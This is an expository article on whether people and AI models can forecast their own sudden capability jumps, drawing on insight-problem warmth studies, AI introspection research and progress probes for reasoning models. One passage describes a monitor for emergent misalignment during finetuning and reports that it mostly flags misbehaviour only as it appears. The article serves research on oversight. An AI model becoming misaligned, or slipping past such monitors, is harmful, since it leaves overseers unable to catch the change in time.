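# Can a System's Own Sense of Progress Forecast Its Sudden Capability Jumps?

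## What counts as forecasting a jump

A forecast of a capability jump is a warning that a person or an AI system is about to become able to do something it could not do before. Research on human problem solving gives a reason to doubt that the solver can provide this warning. *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) found that people working on insight problems (puzzles solved by a single realisation) mostly do not feel the answer coming. Their ratings of how close they were barely rose in the last minute before a correct solution, while ratings on algebra exercises climbed steadily.

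Artificial neural networks also gain abilities abruptly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one if a little extra training can add an ability. So it would be useful to know whether anything in the system itself signals the gain beforehand.

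A *jump* is a gain in measured ability that is abrupt compared with the period over which someone observes the system. The definition includes the observation period because a change that takes 2,000 training steps looks gradual to someone who checks every step, but vertical on a plot of 100,000 steps. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen and colleagues tested whether a language model's grasp of syntax only appeared sudden because it was plotted against training steps. They replotted it against the network's distance from its starting point and against the length of the path it had travelled, and the change was still abrupt on both scales.

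The word "measured" also matters because a pass-or-fail test score can jump while the underlying probability of a right answer rises gradually. This is the standing objection to many reported emergent abilities (abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones). Researchers also have to decide when the jump happened, and it works better to use the moment a model reaches a fixed score chosen beforehand. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, first dated the jump to when a model reached half of its own best score, but dropped that rule after it failed twice, once because a single outlier late in training moved the threshold.

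Jumps occur on three time scales. Within one problem, a solver can go from lacking the answer to having it in seconds or minutes. Within one training run, jumps are measured in training steps. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing itself, picked up many human chess concepts between its 10,000th and 30,000th step, according to work by McGrath and colleagues cited in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Across successive models, jumps occur over months, when a new model can do what its predecessor could not. These are rather different events. For example, when a language model solves a problem midway through an attempt, it is still the same network with different text as input.

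### Inside a training run

A language model is a network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, a program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that did come next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely. Each adjustment is a *training step*. Engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. They test the model on *held-out data*, which is kept out of training, to find out whether it has learned something general or only memorised.

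The *loss* is the average error that training reduces. For a language model it is the mean, over N tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token i, given the tokens before it)

A correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.5, 4.61 if the model gave it 0.01, and nothing if the model gave it 1. On held-out text, the same average is called *log-perplexity*.

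The loss is an average over tokens, so it can hide a jump. Suppose an ability matters for one token in a thousand, and the model's probability for those tokens rises suddenly from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the overall loss falls by only 0.0045, too little to notice on a loss curve. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which this is normal. In it, a model learns many separate skills, each perhaps abruptly, but the overall loss falls smoothly because some skills are needed more often in the data than others.

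As the network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, and passes it to the next layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover information from hidden states, such as whether the answer the model is writing is correct. A *chain of thought* is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before giving its final answer, and it is sometimes hidden from the user.

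### Three signals, and how far each is the system's own

A *self-report* is what a person or model says about its own progress or chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) distinguish estimates a model gives before an attempt from those it gives afterwards. Only the estimates given before can forecast anything. Even when asked for an estimate first, a reasoning model can solve a whole coding task in its hidden chain of thought before stating its chance of success, so Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for single-step tasks.

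Of the three signals, only the self-report is a statement by the system about itself, but that does not show that it rests on anything private. Philosophers say that someone has *privileged access* when they know their own state in a way that others cannot, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as the example. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song and colleagues, 2025) tests for this access by checking whether a model reports its own state better than a second model that sees the same prompt and output. The state tested was sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. The models did not pass. After being asked to write a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and an outside model guessed just as well.

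Other evidence points the opposite way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model, after some extra training, predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the model might work out the response it would give and base its prediction on that, without monitoring itself. This objection is more serious for a philosopher than for a forecaster, who can use the prediction however the model produced it. The forecaster needs to know whether the self-report beats an *outside predictor*, meaning a forecast made without it, for example from how others fared on the same problem. In Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiments, other people's results predicted a person's success better than that person's own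 expectations did.

The loss is the system's own in a weaker sense, because it measures the error in the network's predictions and training uses it to adjust the network. But the training program computes it, and in ordinary training the model never gets the figure in a form it could talk about.

An *internal progress measure* is a quantity that researchers compute from a network's weights or activations (the numbers it produces while running) to track the growth of a solution. Boaz Barak and colleagues, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), define a progress measure broadly, as any function of the training state that carries information about the time left until the network reaches the solution. Formally, ρ(θ) is a progress measure if it is not statistically independent of t* − t, where θ is the current state, t is the current step and t* is the step at which the network reaches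 the solution. By that definition, almost every training process has one. The only exception is a process without memory, like radioactive decay, where the time left never depends on the time already passed.

So it is easy to show that some such quantity exists, but hard to find one that people can compute and interpret in time. Nanda and colleagues describe the target more narrowly, as metrics that improve smoothly and precede the new behaviour. The search rests on the hope that a jump in test scores is the late, visible result of a slow change inside the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies this picture to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

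### Scoring a forecast

Meteorologists learned early that counting correct forecasts is a poor way to judge warnings of rare events. In 1884 the meteorologist John Finley published tornado forecasts, and 96.6% of them were right. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, recounts a critic's reply that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes and issued 72 false alarms. Modern studies of American tornado warnings, such as *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, track how early the warnings came, how many tornadoes were warned of and how many alarms were false.

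The same quantities apply to jumps. *Lead time* is how long before the jump a signal gives an alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm in a case where the jump never comes. False alarms can be expressed as a percentage in two ways, which the US National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* warns against mixing up. The false-alarm *rate* is the share of uneventful cases that drew an alarm, which for Finley was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. The false-alarm *ratio* is the share of alarms that were wrong, which for Finley was 72 out of 100. Howe uses the rate for training runs. Calculating it requires runs in which the ability never appears, so it can't be calculated for a study that includes only successful runs.

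Many self-reports are probabilities, which require two more scores. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A well-calibrated model solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Barkan and colleagues measure overconfidence as the average predicted success rate minus the true one. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher estimates to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

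A model can do perfectly on one of these scores and badly on the other. For example, if a model solves five tasks out of ten, and it assigned a 95% chance of success to each task it solved and 85% to each it failed, its AUROC is 1 but it is overconfident by 40 percentage points on average. If it instead assigned 50% to every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the tasks it solves from those it fails. For this reason, Glahn (2004), reviewing a textbook on forecast verification, criticized scores of the AUROC family for ignoring calibration.

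Neither score measures how much warning an alarm gives. Suppose ten training runs of the same small model differ only in their random starting weights. The ability arrives at step 6,000 in the first run, at 6,200 in the second, and so on up to 7,800 in the tenth. Alarm A always goes off 50 steps before the jump, and alarm B always goes off 1,000 steps before it. Both alarms put the runs in exactly the order of their jumps, so both have a perfect rank correlation of 1. But if engineers test the model every 100 steps, alarm A gives them little useful warning. In the first run it sounds at step 5,950, and the routine test at step 6,000 would have revealed the ability anyway. Alarm B sounds at step 5,000 in that run, early enough for the engineers to pause training or prepare closer tests. Across the ten runs, its 1,000 steps of warning make up between an eighth and a sixth of the training before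 the jump.

Alarm A is a *nowcast* because it detects a jump while the jump is happening and gives no useful warning. Only alarm B is a forecast. Lead time alone is also an inadequate score. A rule that sounds at step 5,000 in every run gives at least as much notice as alarm B in all ten, but it doesn't distinguish early runs from late ones, and it would also sound in a run where the ability never arrived. Howe first planned a comparison on rank correlation alone, but found that it rewarded nowcasts. Howe therefore asks that ranking skill and lead time always be reported together.

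Real monitors can be in alarm A's position. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a change in behaviour rather than ability. Some models start to misbehave on unrelated questions after further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. The monitor tracks hidden states along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. On training data it had not seen, it reached an AUROC of 0.989 with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, but its median lead was zero steps. In 24 runs that turned dangerous, it sounded before the behaviour crossed the danger line in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a lightweight screening test.

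None of these numbers measures what the forecaster had to know beforehand. The forecaster must choose which quantity to watch and what level triggers an alarm. To predict a date, they must also know how long after an alarm the jump usually comes. Barez and colleagues note that in nearly all existing demonstrations, researchers took a finished model, worked out its mechanism, and then traced it back through saved checkpoints. This can show that a sign was present, but not that anyone could have recognized it at the time.

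### A person inside a problem, a model across its training

The comparison between human solvers and neural networks has limits, mostly in self-report. A person stuck on a puzzle remembers the last ten minutes of failed attempts. A reasoning model in the middle of a problem is in a similar position, because its chain of thought so far remains part of its input. But a network at step 6,000 of its training can't compare itself with its state at step 5,000, which survives only as a file on the engineers' disks. Engineers normally test checkpoints on tasks and seldom ask the model about its own progress. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes the usual routine as training a model once, freezing it and deploying it, whereas a person's brain changes with each success and failure.

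Training leaves traces that a model can learn to report. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small model on six sets of facts in sequence. Probes on its activations could distinguish the first set from the last about 90% of the time, and after extra training the model itself could name the stage an item came from with about 80% accuracy. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an add-on that lets a model describe in words how later training has changed it. Both kinds of self-report required additional training and concerned changes that had already happened, so neither shows that a model can forecast what it will learn next.

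Successive models lack even this much continuity. Each new model is usually a separate network with its own training run, so an older model that estimated its successor's capabilities would be making a forecast about another system.

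## People rating how close they are to a solution

The human evidence covers the shortest of the three time scales, a single attempt at a single problem. Psychologists collect *warmth ratings* by asking people every few seconds how close they feel to solving a problem. The scale runs from cold to hot, as in the children's game. According to Metcalfe and Wiebe, Herbert Simon and colleagues had argued that people work through problems by comparing their current position with the goal and making moves that bring them nearer. People who search this way need a running estimate of the distance left, which they could presumably report, so their ratings should rise as they get closer.

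### Warmth before the answer

In 1986, Janet Metcalfe asked people working on insight puzzles and anagrams to rate their warmth, or how close they felt to a solution, every ten seconds on a ten-point scale. On 78% of the items they solved correctly, the rating rose by no more than one point over the whole attempt. Ratings climbed more gradually before wrong answers, and high warmth just before an answer was a sign that it would be wrong. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, later suggested that people with a merely passable answer had been convincing themselves it was right.

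That experiment did not show whether warmth ever rises before a correct answer. To find out, Metcalfe and Wiebe ran two experiments comparing insight problems with problems that people solve step by step.

The first experiment gave 26 volunteers five insight problems and five multistep puzzles, such as measuring out 77 ounces of water with containers that hold 163, 14, 25 and 11 ounces. Every 15 seconds, when the experimenter gave a click, the volunteers rated how close they felt to a solution by putting a slash through a new three-centimetre line that ran from cold on the left to hot on the right. The analysis excluded seven volunteers who either solved no problems of one kind or solved them too fast to leave any ratings, so 19 remained. The second experiment replaced the puzzles with exercises from a high-school algebra textbook and allowed four minutes per problem. Of its 73 students,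 39 gave usable warmth ratings.

In one of the insight problems, water lilies double in area every day and cover a whole lake on day 60, and the solver has to find the day on which they cover half of it. Many people start calculating from day 1, or answer 30. The answer is 59, which is obvious once the solver thinks of working backwards from day 60. In one of the algebra exercises, the solver has to factor x² + 6x + 9, and each step leaves visibly less to do. The solver looks for two numbers that multiply to 9 and add up to 6, finds 3 and 3, and writes (x + 3)².

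Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the rise in warmth in two ways because they could not decide which was better. *Differential warmth* is the last rating before the answer minus the first rating. They ignored the rating given with the answer, which was always hot. *Angular warmth* is the slope between the same two ratings, so it takes time into account. If two people go from cold to the middle of the line, one in a minute and the other in two, their differential warmth is equal, but the faster person has the higher angular warmth.

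They then compared the two kinds of problem with Goodman and Kruskal's *gamma*, a correlation for rankings. For one person, take every pair made up of one solved insight problem and one solved noninsight problem. Let C be the number of pairs in which warmth rose more on the noninsight problem, and D the number in which it rose more on the insight problem. Then

G = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma ignores ties. It is 1 if warmth always rose more on the noninsight problem, 0 if there was no tendency either way, and −1 if warmth always rose more on the insight problem. Someone who solved three problems of each kind has nine pairs. If warmth rose more on the noninsight problem in six of them and on the insight problem in the other three, gamma is (6 − 3)/9, or .33.

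The average gamma was .26 for angular warmth and .23 for differential warmth in the first experiment, and .35 and .32 in the second. These effects are modest. A gamma of .35 means that warmth rose more on the algebra problem in about 68% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

The first experiment is also weaker than it looks. Metcalfe and Wiebe call both of its correlations significant at the 5% level, but the t values they give, 2.02 and 1.63 with 18 degrees of freedom, fall just short of the usual cut-offs of 2.10 for a two-tailed test and 1.73 for the one-tailed test they applied to the second figure. The second experiment had twice as many people, and its t values of 3.10 and 2.56 are well above the cut-offs, so most of the evidence comes from its comparison with algebra.

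Ratings taken every 15 seconds can also miss brief feelings of getting close. A feeling that began five seconds before the answer would fall between two ratings about two times in three. Some solutions come too early to be rated at all. *The Penny Drops*, an article on cryptic crosswords, cites a study of word-association problems in which 171 of 218 insight solutions came almost immediately, after 7.1 seconds on average. Warmth studies have to discard cases like these, so they describe only sudden solutions that took a while to come. And because Metcalfe and Wiebe analysed warmth only for correct solutions, their results can't show how often ratings rose on an algebra problem without a correct solution following.

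### Predictions made before the attempt

The second experiment also tested *feeling of knowing*, which is a person's judgement of how likely they are to solve a problem before they attempt it. The experimenter removed any problems the student could answer on sight, then gave the student five problems of one kind on index cards. The student lined up the cards from most to least likely to be solved within four minutes, then estimated the probability of solving each one. Later the student did the same with the other kind of problem.

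Gamma (G) measures how good these rankings were, but each pair now consists of a problem the student solved and one the student failed, and the pair counts in the student's favour if the solved problem ranked higher. Calculating gamma requires at least one success and one failure on each kind of problem, which 48 students had. Without ties, (1 + G)/2 is the AUROC, which here is the share of pairs in the right order. Five problems give at most six pairs, so one student's gamma is very rough and only the average across students is informative.

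The average was .40 for algebra and .08 for insight problems, and Metcalfe and Wiebe could not distinguish the .08 from zero. The students' stated probabilities gave similar results, .40 and .15. So before starting, students had some idea which algebra exercises they would solve, but almost no idea which insight problems they would solve.

People were overconfident about both insight problems and algebra. They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems and solved 34%. On algebra, they expected to solve 73% and solved 55%. Their overconfidence was seven points greater on insight problems, but Metcalfe and Wiebe call this result "fairly weak" because it was significant only on a one-tailed test and might disappear on a different scale.

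Low gammas for insight would mean little if the insight problems were all about equally hard, because there would be nothing to predict. To check, Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked the problems by how many students had solved each one and used that ranking to predict individual results. This outside predictor did far better than the students.

| Basis of the ranking | Insight problems | Algebra problems |
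|---|---|---|
| The student's own feeling of knowing | .08 (54% of pairs in the right order) | .40 (70%) |
| How many students solved the problem | .77 (89%) | .60 (80%) |

Each student's own results made up 2.1% of the difficulty ranking, which slightly favours the outside predictor but is far too little to explain the difference. Metcalfe and Wiebe concluded that the idea that solvers have privileged access to information about their own chances was "overwhelmingly wrong in this experiment". The same comparison is possible for language models, with other models' success rates in place of other students'.

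The outside predictor is seriously limited as a forecast, though, because it requires other people's results on the same problem, and there are none for a problem that nobody has solved. It also forecasts only whether a person will succeed within four minutes, not when.

People are better at predicting what they will remember. In another 1986 study, Metcalfe gave people trivia questions that they couldn't answer at once, such as the name of the underground villains in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, and asked them to rank the questions by how likely they were to remember the answer later. These rankings predicted memory well, but their rankings of insight problems again failed to predict which ones they would solve.

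People's first impression of a puzzle can partly predict how long they will take to solve it, even when the puzzle calls for reinterpretation. Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, gave 160 people rebuses, in which the layout of a word stands for a phrase. For example, KNOW LEDGE stands for a gap in one's knowledge. People rated the difficulty of each rebus within five seconds of seeing it. They took longer to solve the rebuses they had rated as harder, but the ratings predicted solving time less well when the solution came with a stronger *Aha experience*, the feeling that an answer has suddenly appeared and is obviously right.

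### Which solutions are sudden?

These results depend on which problems are classed as insight problems. Metcalfe and Wiebe took theirs from earlier literature, left out some that people in previous experiments had described as a grind, and admitted that their criterion "was not well defined". They then proposed using their finding as the definition, so that a problem would count as an insight problem for a particular person if that person's warmth ratings stayed flat and then jumped at the solution.

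Defining insight by flat warmth ratings risks circularity, because it would then be true by definition that insight comes without a feeling of warmth. The 1987 experiments avoid this circularity because Metcalfe and Wiebe had sorted the problems before anyone rated them. But later studies that adopted the definition could not use it to test the claim again. Testing it would require some other sign that a solution was sudden, and the usual choice is to ask people after each answer whether they had an Aha experience.

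Flat warmth ratings and reported Aha moments agree poorly as signs of insight. In Laukkonen and Tangen's *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments* (2018), 80 students worked on 20 verbal insight problems, rating their warmth every ten seconds and reporting after each answer whether they had had an Aha moment. Only 180 of the 631 correct solutions came with two or more warmth ratings. Among these, flat warmth and a reported Aha were almost uncorrelated from problem to problem (r = .08). The paper's breakdown of the cases suggests slightly more agreement, since students reported an Aha after 76% of the solutions with flat warmth and 51% of those with rising warmth.

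Laukkonen and Tangen point out that a rise in warmth doesn't rule out a sudden solution. Someone may feel steady progress with a hopeless approach, abandon it, and then suddenly see the answer. Their feeling of warmth was sincere but unrelated to the solution. Laukkonen and Tangen therefore recommend warmth ratings as a measure of perceived progress, but advise against using them alone to decide whether an insight occurred. Perceived progress is the right thing to measure for forecasting, because the Aha question is asked only after the solution.

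Problems also don't fall neatly into two types. In *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (2016), Webb, Little and Cropper gave students in three experiments classic insight problems, supposedly noninsight problems, and word puzzles, and asked them to rate the strength of their Aha experience from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, with 193 students, classic insight problems averaged 45 and noninsight problems 35, a real difference but not enough to make them separate categories. One noninsight problem is to sort two heavy and two light coins with two weighings. Webb and colleagues note that a person without training in logic may well solve it through a sudden realisation. They also cite an earlier study in which 12–13% of noninsight problems produced the flat warmth pattern.

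This objection can work in favour of the 1987 result. If some students solved the lily problem methodically and others solved an algebra exercise in a flash of insight, the two sets would differ less than sudden and gradual solutions do, and a gamma of .35 would understate the true difference. But the sets may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty or the number of steps. A fairer test would compare sudden and gradual solutions to the same problems.

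Hedne and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 51 students at the University of Bergen, who watched 15-second videos of 32 magic tricks and tried to work out how the magician did them. In one trick, a ball vanishes and reappears under a cup. Some people realise all at once that there are two identical balls, while others work it out after noticing that the magician never put the ball in his hand. Each video played up to three times, and students gave up to five warmth ratings along the way. After each attempt, they said whether they had had an Aha experience, which the instructions described as a solution appearing "out of nowhere". They reported one for 29% of the 971 solutions the researchers kept.

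Warmth did not differ significantly between solutions with and without an Aha. On a scale of 1 to 100, ratings rose by an average of 2.9 points before solutions with an Aha and 0.3 points before those without one. This contradicts the 1987 finding that the two kinds of solution differ. But it doesn't support the idea that people feel a solution coming, because warmth barely rose in either group. These figures exclude the final rating, because people might have already solved the trick but not yet pressed the key. With that rating included, warmth rose by about 12 points in both groups.

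The comparison was also rather weak, because only 50 solutions with an Aha and 162 without had enough ratings to analyse. Each of these had three or four ratings, whereas the first 1987 experiment allowed up to 40. Hedne and colleagues, who include Metcalfe, suggest another reason for the discrepancy. In 1987 people had to be sure of an answer before they gave it, so part of the gradual rise on noninsight problems may have come from people persuading themselves that an answer they already had would do. In the magic-trick study, people could answer and then report low confidence. If this explanation is right, the rise on noninsight problems was less of a forecast than it appeared.

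Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, found that warmth, or how close people felt to a solution, rose more sharply before solutions that came with an Aha. They gave 36 adults 90 riddles, each with three words, and asked for a fourth word that forms a compound with all of them. For power, shoe and radish, it is horse. People had 30 seconds per riddle and rated their warmth from 0 to 4 about every five seconds. Over the last three ratings before a correct answer, warmth rose by 2.59 points if the solution came with an Aha and by 1.43 if it didn't. The ratings before an Aha started lower and ended higher than those before other correct answers.

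Kizilirmak and colleagues suggest that the magic-trick study may have missed the effect because few of its solutions came with an Aha, compared with 76% of the correct solutions to their riddles. The two studies also described the Aha experience differently to participants. The riddle study's data quickly become sparse for longer attempts. When Kizilirmak and colleagues separated riddles by the number of ratings before the solution, the curves with and without an Aha differed for riddles solved after three and five ratings but overlapped completely for four. Only nine people contributed to the five-rating curves.

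The riddle study also gives the strongest support for warmth as a warning, because ratings rose a lot in about the last ten seconds before sudden solutions, a third of the time allowed. But its analysis included the final rating, which Hedne and colleagues had excluded from theirs, so some people may have found the word before they rated themselves hot, which would make those ratings nowcasts at best.

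Unlike the 1987 experiments, the study includes warmth ratings for problems that people failed to solve. Average warmth on those riddles stayed between 0 and 1 for the full 30 seconds, so people seldom felt close to a solution. However, Kizilirmak and colleagues excluded riddles that people answered incorrectly, which is where Metcalfe had found the misleading rise in 1986. The low warmth on unsolved riddles therefore doesn't show that false alarms are rare overall.

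### Confidence after the answer

Experimenters ask people about an Aha experience after they have solved the problem, so their reports can't forecast the jump. The experience is easy to mistake for a premonition because people remember it as part of finding the answer. It is considerably better at indicating whether an answer is right than warmth ratings, which measure how close people feel to a solution, are at forecasting one.

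In the magic-trick study, 57% of solutions with an Aha were correct, compared with 37% of solutions without one. Students were also more confident in solutions with an Aha, rating their confidence at 78 out of 100 compared with 69, although the instructions had not mentioned confidence. In the three experiments by Webb and colleagues, students who reported stronger Aha experiences on classic insight problems also tended to solve more of them, with correlations between .40 and .50. On noninsight problems, the correlations were .02, .24 and .19. Individual answers were also more likely to be correct when the Aha was stronger.

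Hedne and colleagues used a version of the AUROC to measure how well each student's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The average was .57 for solutions that came with an Aha, which was not reliably better than chance, and .64 for solutions without one. The difference was not significant, so it doesn't show that insight makes people worse judges of their answers. But on a multiple-choice test straight afterwards, students stuck with the option closest to their own wrong answer more often if that answer had come with an Aha (63% of the time) than if it hadn't (51%).

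Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) define the *insight fallacy* as concluding that an idea must be true only because it came with an Aha. They suggest that people use the feeling as a rule of thumb for judging their own ideas, which works in some settings and misleads in others. Grimmer (2022) describes research suggesting that the certainty of an Aha can transfer to something else that happens at about the same time.

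People also have Aha moments when generating ideas, not just when solving problems. In *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026) had students solve word puzzles and list things such as fruits, metals and objects that make noise. The Ahas students reported while listing were as strong as those they reported while solving puzzles. Five of the 77 students were excluded because they reported a maximum-strength Aha every time, even when they had given no answer. Self-reports like these depend a good deal on how people understand the question.

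### Signs that people do not report

Solvers' behaviour might show that an answer is near even if they can't say so. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, which applies eye tracking to matchstick puzzles, argues that eye movements are useful here because people may be unaware of how their solution is developing. The clearest example comes from anagrams.

Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, tracked the eyes of 60 students as they worked on 72 anagrams. Each display showed a three-letter string surrounded by three single letters. The solution was a five-letter word, such as TOUCH, that used the whole string and two of the single letters. Students knew that the remaining letter was a distractor, but not which letter it was. They had 45 seconds for each anagram and were told to respond as fast as possible, without checking their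 answer first. Afterwards they said whether the solution had come suddenly or step by step.

Students solved 53% of the anagrams, in 14.3 seconds on average, and described 69% of those solutions as sudden. In successful attempts, they looked at the distractor letter as much as at a useful letter during the first half, but less during the second. By then they had evidently begun to treat the distractor as irrelevant, and this was equally true of solutions they described as sudden. In failed attempts, they looked slightly longer at the distractor than at a useful letter. Ellis and Reingold add that in an earlier experiment with a similar task, the shift began several seconds before the solution.

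So part of the solution can be in place before the person reports having it, and a sudden solution can feel more abrupt than the process behind it. Researchers hope to find the same pattern inside neural networks. But the eye movements would be hard to use for predicting when someone is about to solve an anagram. To interpret them, the experimenter must know which letter is the distractor, and so must already know a good deal about the answer. The division into halves also depends on when the student responded, which can't be known in advance. And Ellis and Reingold averaged over many attempts, which shows that a difference exists but not how often it would give a false alarm on a single anagram.

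Pauses are a simpler sign. Chandolia and colleagues report that in earlier research on generating ideas, people paused 6.5 seconds longer before answers that came with an Aha than before other answers. An observer could time a pause without knowing the answer. But people also pause when they are completely stuck, so a pause alone doesn't show that an idea is coming.

Having people talk while they work is another way to look for signs, but it may interfere with what it measures. In *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993), Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks interrupted people during insight problems and asked some of them to put their strategies into words. Those people later solved significantly fewer problems than people who did an unrelated activity during the interruption. Rating warmth is much less demanding than describing a strategy, but it also interrupts the work.

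Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, recorded 189 people thinking aloud over five matchstick problems. Each problem was a false equation in Roman numerals that became true if the person moved one stick. For example, moving a stick from the seven to the six turns VI = VII + I into VII = VI + I. One group's problems all needed the same kind of move, while the other group's each needed a different kind. People had four minutes per problem and solved 47.5% of them.

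Speech did change around a person's first success. People spoke for a larger share of the time on the first problem they solved than on the ones they had failed before it, by 5.7 percentage points in the group with repeated moves and 4.0 points in the other. They also considered about two fewer candidate moves. A classifier given only the content of their speech distinguished solved from unsolved problems with 72% accuracy.

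These results don't show that speech can predict a solution in advance. Nasvytis and Fan compared speech across whole problems, so the recording of a solved problem includes the moment of solution and anything the person said before submitting it. Unsolved problems also always lasted the full four minutes, and people may fall silent towards the end of a long failed attempt. A forecast would have to use only the first minute or two of speech, which Nasvytis and Fan did not test. They also didn't ask about Aha experiences, so their data can't separate sudden solutions from gradual ones.

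The study does show when people become able to describe their discovery. After their first success, people in the repeated-move group solved 84% of the remaining problems, compared with 44% in the other group. They also began to remark that they had seen that kind of problem before. Such remarks made up 0.3% of what they said on the first problem they solved and 2.1% on later ones they solved.

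## Reasoning models reporting progress while they solve a problem

A reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so researchers can have it report partway through how far along it is, much as psychologists collect warmth ratings from people. They can also use probes to read its hidden states at every token. Most studies that use probes are done on small or medium-sized models with open weights, because probes need access to the hidden states.

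### A progress bar for a chain of thought

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested three small models from 2025: Qwen3-0.6B, DeepScaleR-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. They had each model write one reasoning trace for each of about 25,000 maths questions, then divided every trace into ten equal parts. They trained probes to predict, from the hidden state at a single token, which tenth of the trace the token came from.

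The best probe, on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, picked the right tenth 35.9% of the time, where chance would give 10%, and its average error was 1.1 tenths. On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers held out of training, accuracy fell to 21.2% and the average error rose to 2.0 tenths. The accuracy of the same kind of probe on DeepScaleR fell from 31% to 13%, barely above chance.

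Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained the models to print a progress bar. They split finished maths traces into segments and after each segment inserted a number from 0 to 100 for the share of the trace completed. In one version, they hid some of the earlier numbers so that the model could not simply continue a regular series. The resulting numbers are self-reports, but the model learned to make them from labels that can only be computed from the finished trace, whereas people in the warmth experiments needed no such training.

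Qwen3-4B gave the most accurate progress reports on maths problems, with an average error of 16.1 percentage points. Always reporting 50% would give an average error of 25 points if the reports were spread evenly over the trace. Qwen3-0.6B did worse than that, with an average error of 28 points.

The study also compared the progress bar with baselines that ignore what the model has written. One of them divides the number of tokens so far by the average length of a trace on that benchmark. If traces average 8,000 tokens, it reports 50% at token 4,000, whatever the text contains. Another takes the model's previous report, works out the total length it implied, and updates the percentage for the tokens written since. These are the average errors for Qwen3-4B, in percentage points:

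| Source of the estimate | Maths problems | Logic and spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| The model's progress bar | 16 | 16 |
| Position and average length for the task | 24 | 9 |
| Position and median length for the task | 28 | 6 |
| Position and the model's previous report | 17 | 16 |

On maths, the progress bar did better than the baselines based on average and median length, so it contained some information beyond position in the trace. But extrapolating from the previous report did nearly as well, so the text written between two reports added little. On the puzzles, both length baselines easily beat the model. These baselines have an unfair advantage, because they use the lengths of the finished test traces, which nobody would have during a live run.

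### Position in the trace and nearness to a solution

The main objection to this study, which Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues share, is that its labels measure position in the trace. If a model finds the answer a fifth of the way through and spends the rest of the trace checking it, the correct label at that point is still 20%. A trace that ends in a wrong answer still reaches 100%. A model can therefore report its progress accurately and still fail. The trained Qwen3-4B solved only 1.8% of the puzzles, yet its progress reports were about as accurate there as on maths.

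The label also depends on chance. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can continue the same text in many ways. Suppose it has written 5,000 tokens, and three sampled continuations run for another 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 tokens. The "true" progress at token 5,000 is then

5,000 / 6,000 = 83%, 5,000 / 10,000 = 50%, or 5,000 / 20,000 = 25%.

All three continuations share the same text and hidden states up to that point. The best single report, 50%, would be off by an average of 19 percentage points. Using the average remaining length of 7,000 tokens gives 42%, which is wrong for all three continuations.

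In practice the lengths varied much less than this. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues stopped each model at 3,000 places in its maths traces and sampled eight continuations from each place. For Qwen3-4B, the implied progress values differed from their average by only 2.7 points, so random variation in length explains little of the 16-point error. A better progress bar should therefore be possible, though it would still be a forecast of when the model will stop writing.

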